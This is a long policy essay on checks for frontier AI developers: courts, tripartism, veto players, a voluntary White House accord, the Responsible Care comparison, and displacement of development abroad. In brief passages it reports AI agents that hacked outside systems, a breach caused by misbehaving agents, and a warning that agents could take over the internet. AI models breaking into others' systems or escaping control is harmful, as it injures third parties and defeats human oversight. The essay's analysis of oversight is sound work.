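The Pentagon case shows that courts can make officials give reasons and can expose false ones, but the judgment came months after the dispute began in February. The export controls lasted only 18 days, too short a time for an ordinary lawsuit to get far. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but often with little time to understand the technical evidence. Courts can do even less when the government makes a request instead of issuing an order. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so it had no order to challenge, and Trump's executive order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

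Censorship law offers a way to keep review fast. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A similar rule for AI could let an agency stop a model at once but end the restriction after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. But a dangerous model might then return because the government could not prepare its case in time.

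Congress mostly acts after the fact. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the restrictions had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). This was useful to know, but the models were already available again. Conner proposes letting Congress override a restriction. The president could normally veto the override, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to overrule the official most likely to be abusing the power. A time limit on restrictions, written into the original law, would be a stronger check because a restriction would lapse if Congress did nothing.

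Using several evaluators can reduce errors and favouritism, but much depends on how the law combines their judgments. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either evaluator can block a release, 4% of dangerous models get through and 19% of safe ones are blocked. Requiring both to object would block only 1% of safe models but let through 36% of dangerous ones.

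| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either evaluator can stop a model | 4% | 19% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36% | 1% |

A reasonable compromise is to let either evaluator impose a short stop and require both to agree before extending it. If they work at the same time, the second evaluator adds little delay. Making them independent is harder. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give a Commerce Department testing center early access to their models. But the same department restricted Anthropic's models. The August framework involves various officials instead of a single office, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those officials all work for the same president, though, so a second opinion from a body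 outside the administration would be more valuable.

### A seat for public-interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed the enforcement pyramid, also proposed a remedy for capture called tripartism. The law would give a public-interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. A captured regulator and a company may both prefer to overlook a violation, but the group can still take the company to court.

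Tripartism could also restrain arbitrary power, although Ayres and Braithwaite designed it mainly to prevent capture. The Commerce Department and Anthropic spent over two weeks privately negotiating the return of Fable 5. A public interest group at the talks could have reported whether officials asked only for better safeguards or also for concessions unrelated to safety, such as on military use. Outsiders currently lack such information about companies too. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says of harmful capabilities that companies might be building, "we wouldn't know" (The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*).

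The group may be no more trustworthy than the developers or the regulator. It could leak secrets, depend on donors with a stake in the outcome, or become too friendly with the people it is supposed to watch. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role, so that one that becomes too lenient can be replaced. Choosing the group is especially difficult in AI, where some organisations want development to pause and others want defenders to get new models sooner. If the White House chose, it could pick an ally.

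Giving a representative a seat in the talks without a veto need not slow an emergency decision much. The law could require representatives to get security clearance in advance, so that one could join within hours, and let the talks go ahead if nobody came. Lawsuits would take longer, and a group opposed to all frontier development could use them to delay every release. Limiting suits to claims that the regulator ignored its own rules or evidence would reduce that risk, but only if the rules were public.

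## From public suspicion to law, and why it stalls

Most of these checks on developers and regulators would need an act of Congress. Public distrust of AI companies gives Congress a reason to pass one, and distrustful people tend to want more regulation even from a government they consider corrupt. But popular demand often fails to become law, because many people and institutions can block a bill. In September 2026, leaders of several frontier developers called for slower progress and senators from both parties were negotiating safety rules, yet the month ended with a voluntary agreement and no new law.

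### Why people want rules from a government they distrust

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) uses a model to explain why people ask for more government intervention when they distrust their government. Everyone in the model is either civic or uncivic and may start a business. A business's output is worth between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. Uncivic owners also do harm, such as pollution, that costs the public e, an amount larger than 0.5. Voters choose whether officials should control who can start a business. Civic officials refuse everyone because they cannot tell the two types of owner apart. Uncivic officials let in anyone who pays a bribe of 0.5, the amount that earns them the most, but civic applicants refuse to pay.

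If α is the share of people who are civic, the average result per person is:

Without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)e

With regulation: (1 − α)²/2 × (3/4 − e)

Suppose e is 1 and nobody is civic, so every official is corrupt. Without regulation, everyone starts a business, and each business produces 0.5 on average and does harm worth 1, a loss of 0.5 per person. With regulation, the bribe keeps out the less productive half. The remaining businesses produce 0.75 on average and do the same harm each, but there are only half as many, so the loss falls to 0.125 per person and corrupt regulation is better than none. With e at 1, people are better off with regulation whenever fewer than about 46% of them are civic.

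Regulation also sustains distrust, because uncivic officials profit from the rules. In the model, a society can settle into either trust with few rules or distrust and corruption with many.

In data covering up to 57 countries, distrust of other people explained about a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a business legally. Data on individuals showed a similar pattern. In a 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted their government also tended to prefer planning. American opinion on AI looks similar, since far more people want the government involved than trust it.

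These are correlations, and the link between distrust and regulation does not hold among poor countries. The rules cover business permits, prices and wages, which are very different from tests of an AI model. Aghion and colleagues cite earlier research that found that countries with heavier regulation of new businesses had more corruption but not better goods. Distrust can therefore produce a lot of regulation without making anyone safer.

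Real voters have less control over regulation than voters in the model, who get the rules they choose. Public support for price controls explained only 37% of the variation between countries in the regulation of new businesses.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis offers one explanation in his book *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the rules. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players, although two-thirds of each chamber can override the president. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block it.

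Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0, for no rules, to 100, for a licence for every model. Existing rules are at q, and a veto player would most like them at x. If x is higher than q and the player simply prefers whatever is closer to x, the strictest law that player will accept is:

2x − q

With q at 10, a House that wants 60 would accept any proposal on the scale, a Senate that wants 40 would accept up to 70, and a president who wants 15 would accept up to 20. So nothing above 20 can pass. Adding another veto player can lower this limit but never raise it.

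The effect of public distrust on the law depends heavily on whose position it changes. More distrust makes no difference if it only moves the House from 60 to 90, but if it moves the president from 15 to 25, the limit doubles to 40.

Agreement is harder still when a bill has to settle several issues at once. Imagine that 35 senators will support federal safety rules only if states can keep stricter laws of their own, another 35 only if the federal rules replace state laws, and 30 oppose any rules. Seventy senators want regulation, but neither version gets more than 35 votes. Making those 70 more suspicious of AI companies would not necessarily end the gridlock.

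### The call to slow down

Some of the pressure for government action came from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down to gain time, and argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone.

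In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in AI development because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

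Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult without government support.

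Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Cheng called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing to accelerate (2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

Agreement among rivals can look suspicious because a slowdown might protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is more reassuring for the leading companies than for those trying to catch up.

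The design of a slowdown determines whether it would preserve the leaders' advantage. Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and a follower's scores 80. If neither may improve by more than 10 points a year, the gap could still be 20 after two years. If instead nobody may go above 110 for two years, a follower that gains 10 points a year will reach 100 while the leader can reach only 110, so the gap will shrink to 10 or less. The objection that a slowdown protects the leaders is therefore much stronger against a limit on speed than against a temporary ceiling. This example doesn't show how much risk either kind of slowdown would remove.

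### The antitrust suit

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounts to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

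Antitrust law is a form of institutional distrust too. It treats an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as probably harmful to customers, whatever reason the rivals give. Several executives praising the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but the risk of a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to stop executives from discussing training limits with rivals. A legal limit would avoid much of this problem because the companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

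### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) sets out the main terms. Each company would introduce "robust internal controls", bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Some companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to.

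The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms include no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also expected the companies to police each other. This seems optimistic, since rivals rarely see each other's internal practices and the antitrust suit had just made it riskier for them to cooperate.

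The board committee could still be useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who received such warnings directly might have acted on them. But the committee is still part of the company, and an auditor who reports to it has the same weakness as the auditors whom factories in Gujarat chose for themselves, unless someone outside the company appoints the auditor.

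The signatories disagreed on what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows either view, because it suggests it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

### When chemical companies policed themselves

The American chemical industry tried something similar after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989, the industry's trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied whether the code reduced pollution.

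Jennifer Nash compared environmental codes from several American trade associations and found that they arose in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Suspicion can therefore lead companies to regulate themselves even when no law follows.

All of the association's roughly 180 member companies had to adopt Responsible Care. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions. A company could meet its duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the code, but it had never done so.

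King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies, weighting each company's emissions by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that the code made no detectable difference to its members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so anyone looking only at members might have credited their progress to the code.

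One explanation is that companies share the benefit of a good reputation but each pays for its own improvements. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the resulting temptation to free-ride on others' efforts. Membership can also hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones. And since the industry was protecting its reputation, improving its image could be just as effective as reducing air pollution.

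| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Over 100 management practices | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee |
| Outside check | None required | Independent auditor |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | None reported |
| Measure of results | Emissions, which plants had to report by law | None reported |

The accord improves on the original Responsible Care by including outside auditors. The chemical industry's program now requires third-party audits too, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. King and Lenox studied the program before that change, so their results cannot settle how a code with auditors would perform. They suspected that a code also needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders. Antitrust rules often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, so a government would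 probably have to impose them.

The table's last row may matter most. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had little effect only because the law already required plants to report their emissions. Nobody has a comparable public measure of the risk from AI models, so a failure of the accord could go unnoticed for longer.

Amodei is more hopeful about voluntary improvement. In the second part of his essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. Competition for scarce researchers may be stronger in AI than it was in chemicals, but this is his own account of his company's influence. In the same essay, he also proposes legislation covering risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves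 itself, and the pace of development.

### What held up a federal law

Senators had been working on a bill while the companies debated a slowdown. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that the senators disagreed about how far it should go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. That trade-off divides supporters of regulation in the same way as the choice facing the 100 imaginary senators.

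Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on another AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But by September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

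Single senators also stopped individual bills. On September 30, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The next day, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. Senators can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, but a single objection prevents this. Senate leaders can still schedule an ordinary vote, but that takes debating time and usually requires 60 votes.

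Several causes of the delay are easy to confuse:

- **Distrust of developers** mostly increased the demand for a law. It became an obstacle when people suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to protect themselves.
- **Distrust of evaluators**, such as the complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic, probably made it harder to agree on mandatory audits.
- **Partisan conflict** was real but incomplete as an explanation. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favoured stronger rules, but that both parties were divided. Cruz and Blackburn belong to the same party, while Hawley and Blumenthal do not.
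- **Lobbying** probably contributed, although its effect is hard to measure. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had helped fund a political group that opposes AI regulation.
- **Competition with China** gave opponents an argument against any rule that might slow American companies.
- **The calendar** would have been a problem even if everyone had trusted each other, since the midterm elections were only weeks away.

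The president's position seems the most important obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation, so a Senate compromise would still have needed him to change his mind or enough votes to override him. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who helped announce the accord, offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

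### Whether less distrust would have produced stronger rules

Less distrust of developers would probably have produced weaker rules. Of those who could block a law, Trump was the hardest to win over, and he already expressed more confidence in the companies than most of the public did. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. If voters and senators had shared his confidence, they would have had less reason to ask for a law, and the companies would have had less reason to offer even an accord. Responsible Care also began after public confidence in chemical companies had fallen.

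Less distrust of regulators, auditors and the companies that support regulation might have helped turn public suspicion into law. A senator who trusted the regulator would be more willing to let it block models, and companies that trusted the auditors would have one less reason to resist mandatory audits. Opponents would also find it harder to use Anthropic's support as a reason to dismiss a sensible proposal. Such distrust may be well grounded, as the government's treatment of Anthropic shows, but it makes it harder to agree on who should check AI developers.

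Self-regulation can also reduce support for a law. In the earlier example, a president who wanted rules at 15 would accept a law as strict as 20 when existing rules stood at 10. If a voluntary accord convinced him, rightly or wrongly, that existing practice had risen to 14, he would accept nothing stricter than 16 (2 × 15 − 14). But companies that already pay for auditors may resist a law less, particularly if it makes their rivals pay too.

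The accord cannot have been the main reason Congress failed to act in September. Negotiators had been disagreeing for weeks, and Everett and Gold reported that talks had stalled hours before anyone signed the accord. It may have mattered more afterwards, because opponents of a law could cite it.

### The midterms and the new bills

The strongest evidence that public suspicion can still influence federal law is the November 2026 election, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres.

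Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups supporting AI safety did well while the AI industry's groups did poorly, which may make politicians less afraid of the industry's money.

Ballot measures let voters make a rule directly, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, without the agreement of a legislature. But opposition to data centres is a poor guide to opinion on AI safety. People who object to a data centre's noise or a higher electricity bill may have no view on how a developer tests its models, and blocking the data centre would not make those models safer.

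By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
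| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

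These proposals are stronger than the accord because a regulator could stop a company that ignored the rules. Leaving state laws in place removes one objection from people who distrust the companies, but it also drops something the September draft offered to supporters of a single national rule. All three proposals would give new powers to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June on a doubtful legal basis. People who fear that power still have a reason to support a law, because it could set limits that the current unpublished framework does not.

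Trump still holds the presidential veto after the election. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a bill would need considerable Republican support to survive a veto. He might agree to a bill. Officials in his administration have already withdrawn models they considered dangerous, so he seems to object more to binding rules than to government intervention itself.

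Even a bill that passes might take effect too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after signing, so if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei described the danger of agents able to take over the internet, which he estimated could arrive by September 2027.

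## When oversight moves development to other jurisdictions

Even a law that takes effect in time could fail if it pushed dangerous work to where it doesn't apply. Displacement is the movement of development, investment or use to places or suppliers that the oversight does not cover. Opponents of AI rules often warn of displacement, usually to China. But people use the word for several different events, some of which hardly affect safety.

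### Five kinds of displacement

| What happens | Example | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| A company moves | BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States in 2012 | The old regulator may lose access to staff and records |
| Investment or data centres move | Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 and looked for another nearby | Small, if the same company stays under the same rules |
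| A company withholds a product from a market | Apple kept its new Siri off iPhones in the EU in 2026 | Fewer people use the product there, but the model still exists |
| Users switch to foreign or open-weight models | Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Depends on the new model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| Foreign rivals gain ground | A Chinese developer catches up while an American one waits | Depends on how careful the rival is |

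Any of these can happen without the others. A developer can withhold a chatbot from France and keep its researchers in Paris, and Chinese developers can gain American users without any American company leaving. They also affect regulators differently. A country that loses data centres loses jobs and tax revenue, but it can still inspect a developer whose head office stays. If its businesses switch to downloaded models, it may lose much of its control over how the models behave without losing any jobs.

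### What holds a developer in place

A frontier developer is harder to move than most software companies. It needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and if it moved to China it could lose access to the best ones, because the United States limits their export there. Its data centres use as much electricity as a city, and a new connection to the grid can take years. Many of its researchers live around San Francisco and could join a rival instead of emigrating. Most of its investors are American.

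These ties make the company harder to move than any particular training run. A developer can keep its offices in San Francisco and rent computers in another country, so a rule that applies only to models trained at home is fairly easy to avoid. A rule tied to market access applies to whatever the developer sells in a country, wherever it trained the model. *EADC* (2026) explains that the EU's requirements can cover AI systems offered or used in the EU even when the provider is based elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines.

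Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in a country and a safety rule costs it $100 million. If the rule covers only models trained there, and training abroad costs an extra $30 million, the developer saves $70 million by moving the training run. If the rule covers every model sold there, the developer can avoid the $100 million only by giving up the $2 billion. But market access gives a small country much less leverage, because a developer that earned only $50 million there would do better to leave.

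Rules on sales are less suited to models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly. If courts agreed, EU regulators could request information about a model in California that had never been sold in Europe. They would still need the developer's cooperation to get it, and their main leverage would be the threat to the company's other sales.

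### A break-even condition

Oversight can reduce total risk even if it drives some development away. Let h be the average risk from each unit of development before oversight. Afterwards, development that stays carries a lower risk, h₁, and development that moves carries h₂, the risk at its destination. If d is the displaced share, the average risk becomes:

(1 − d)h₁ + dh₂

Oversight still helps if this is less than h. Rearranging gives:

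d < (h − h₁) / (h₂ − h₁)

With h at 10, h₁ at 6 and h₂ at 14, the limit is 4/8, so oversight lowers total risk as long as less than half of development moves. If weaker oversight reduced the risk at home only to 9, the limit would be 1/5. If 30% of development moved, strong oversight would lower the average risk to 8.4, while weak oversight would raise it to 10.5. Weak rules can therefore be worse than none if they drive away as much development as strong ones, although they probably drive away less because they cost less to follow.

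Governments can also raise the limit by making the destination safer. If an agreement with the destination country cut h₂ from 14 to 11, strong oversight would still help with up to 80% of development displaced. If h₂ were no higher than the original h, no amount of displacement could cancel the benefit.

Racing between developers could raise the risk both at home and abroad. Suppose companies abroad sped up to exploit the opening, companies at home cut corners to keep pace, and the risk rose by 1 in both places. With strong oversight, h₁ would be 7 and h₂ would be 15, and the limit would fall from 50% to 37.5%. If racing added 4, oversight would bring no benefit even if no companies left. Hardin's claim that distrust does little harm doesn't account for this possibility.

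The formula assumes that harm is equally bad wherever the development happens. This is reasonable for agents that break into computers in other countries, as OpenAI's did in Germany and Australia, but not for noise from a data centre, which affects only people nearby. The formula also assumes that the development that leaves is of average risk. If the most reckless developer left first, the 10% of development that left could account for much more than 10% of the risk.

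### Self-driving cars, stem cells and crops

Uber is an unusually clear case of a company taking risky AI development to a state with looser rules. In December 2016, it began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the registration of 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver, but listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The crash might have happened in California too, since Uber obtained a permit there in 2017. Relocating a frontier developer would also be far harder than moving a few cars by truck.

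The best-measured case is research on human embryonic stem cells, for which President George W. Bush restricted federal funding in August 2001. Many of his supporters opposed the research because it involved destroying embryos. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) traced citations to a set of core stem-cell papers published before the decision. It compared them with citations to early papers on RNA interference, a biological discovery from the same period that the policy did not affect, to estimate how American stem-cell research would have developed without the restriction.

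American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, which Furman and colleagues attribute to funding from other sources. Work with foreign partners also declined less than work by Americans alone. So scientists mostly adapted without emigrating, some of them with the help of international collaboration.

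For AI, this suggests that restricting one source of support hurts weaker institutions most, while the best-funded ones find a way around the restriction. That would be bad if the best-funded developers were also the most dangerous. But Bush restricted public money and left privately funded research legal, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of a binding rule that applies regardless of how a company funds its work.

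European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops lasted longer and had a larger effect on where development took place. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (Lheureux et al., 2003) found that applications for field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. In its survey of companies and research institutes, 39% said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. BASF cited a lack of public acceptance when it moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, but it kept research sites in Belgium and Berlin.

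Much of the cultivation took place in the Americas, and Europe kept importing large quantities of GM soy for animal feed, so European livestock ate a product that European farmers did not grow. Major scientific reviews have not found that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so there was probably little health risk to reduce, and Europe mostly lost jobs and research. If frontier AI is much more dangerous than GM soy, oversight can improve safety more, but a larger benefit would also be at risk if development moved elsewhere.

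### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. The episode shows how quickly users can get around a national restriction.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared internet use in Italy and other EU countries around Italy's ChatGPT ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, which hide internet traffic and are harder to block, rose by about 9% over the week. People who search for a VPN do not always use one, so the search figure is better evidence of interest than of successful evasion.

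The economic effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban is less certain. Kreitmeir and Raschky at first studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that Italians with an organisational affiliation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban. They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down. But *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ban.

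Italians who evaded the ban used the same ChatGPT as before, so h₂ in the formula was about equal to h. Evasion could therefore weaken the ban's effect but not make matters worse. OpenAI also responded to the ban within a month, because it wanted its Italian users back and could not use a VPN to sell them subscriptions.

### Launches withheld from Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, has the most complete data on withheld products. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

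GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market.

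Europeans rarely had to wait for the most capable model. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could use the model from the start.

Consumer products have taken longer to reach the EU. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots arrived there 18 months after their US launch, and Google's AI summaries of search results followed theirs after nine months. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new Siri would not come to European iPhones and iPads, and gave no launch date. Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals under the Digital Markets Act (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The Act is a competition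 law, so the dispute is weak evidence about the effects of safety rules.

A company may also have political reasons for a delay. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers think American companies hold back products to undermine the rules, while the companies say they are being prudent. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, because a company that wants looser rules may give the same explanation as one that fears a fine.

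Whatever the reason, withholding a product mainly affects its potential users. They lose its benefits and avoid its faults, but the underlying model can still harm them. For example, an agent running in an American data centre can break into a German website even if the agent isn't sold in Germany.

American policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access to AI models than European law. GovAI points to the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the withdrawal a "wake-up call". In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months.

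### Investment and data centres

Europe attracts much less AI investment than the United States, and did so before the AI Act. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* put private AI investment in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States and $1.9 billion in Germany. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024 (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Europe's smaller capital markets and higher energy prices would give investors reasons to prefer America under any rules, so simply comparing the two regions can't show how the Act affected investment.

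Surveys of companies have a similar weakness. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey conducted by the App Association, a trade group with an interest in lighter rules. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones. Stricter European rules might explain, at most, the difference of about 16 percentage points. The survey also measured delays, which don't show that companies moved elsewhere.

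Local opposition does affect where data centres are built. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, estimated in 2025 that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. Some developers then build in the next county, where the same federal and state rules usually apply to their models. Local refusals, including the ballot measures of November 2026, would matter more for safety if enough of them led companies to build abroad, where a foreign government could seize the computers or demand access to them.

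### American companies that use Chinese models

The clearest recent shift in the United States is among users of AI. In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the chairs also wanted to know whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

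The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the shift to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. It found that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and quality companies wanted. Avoiding safety rules was not among the main reasons, and the United States had few to avoid. Most of this switching would therefore have happened anyway and does not count towards d in the formula.

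IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details for three companies:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
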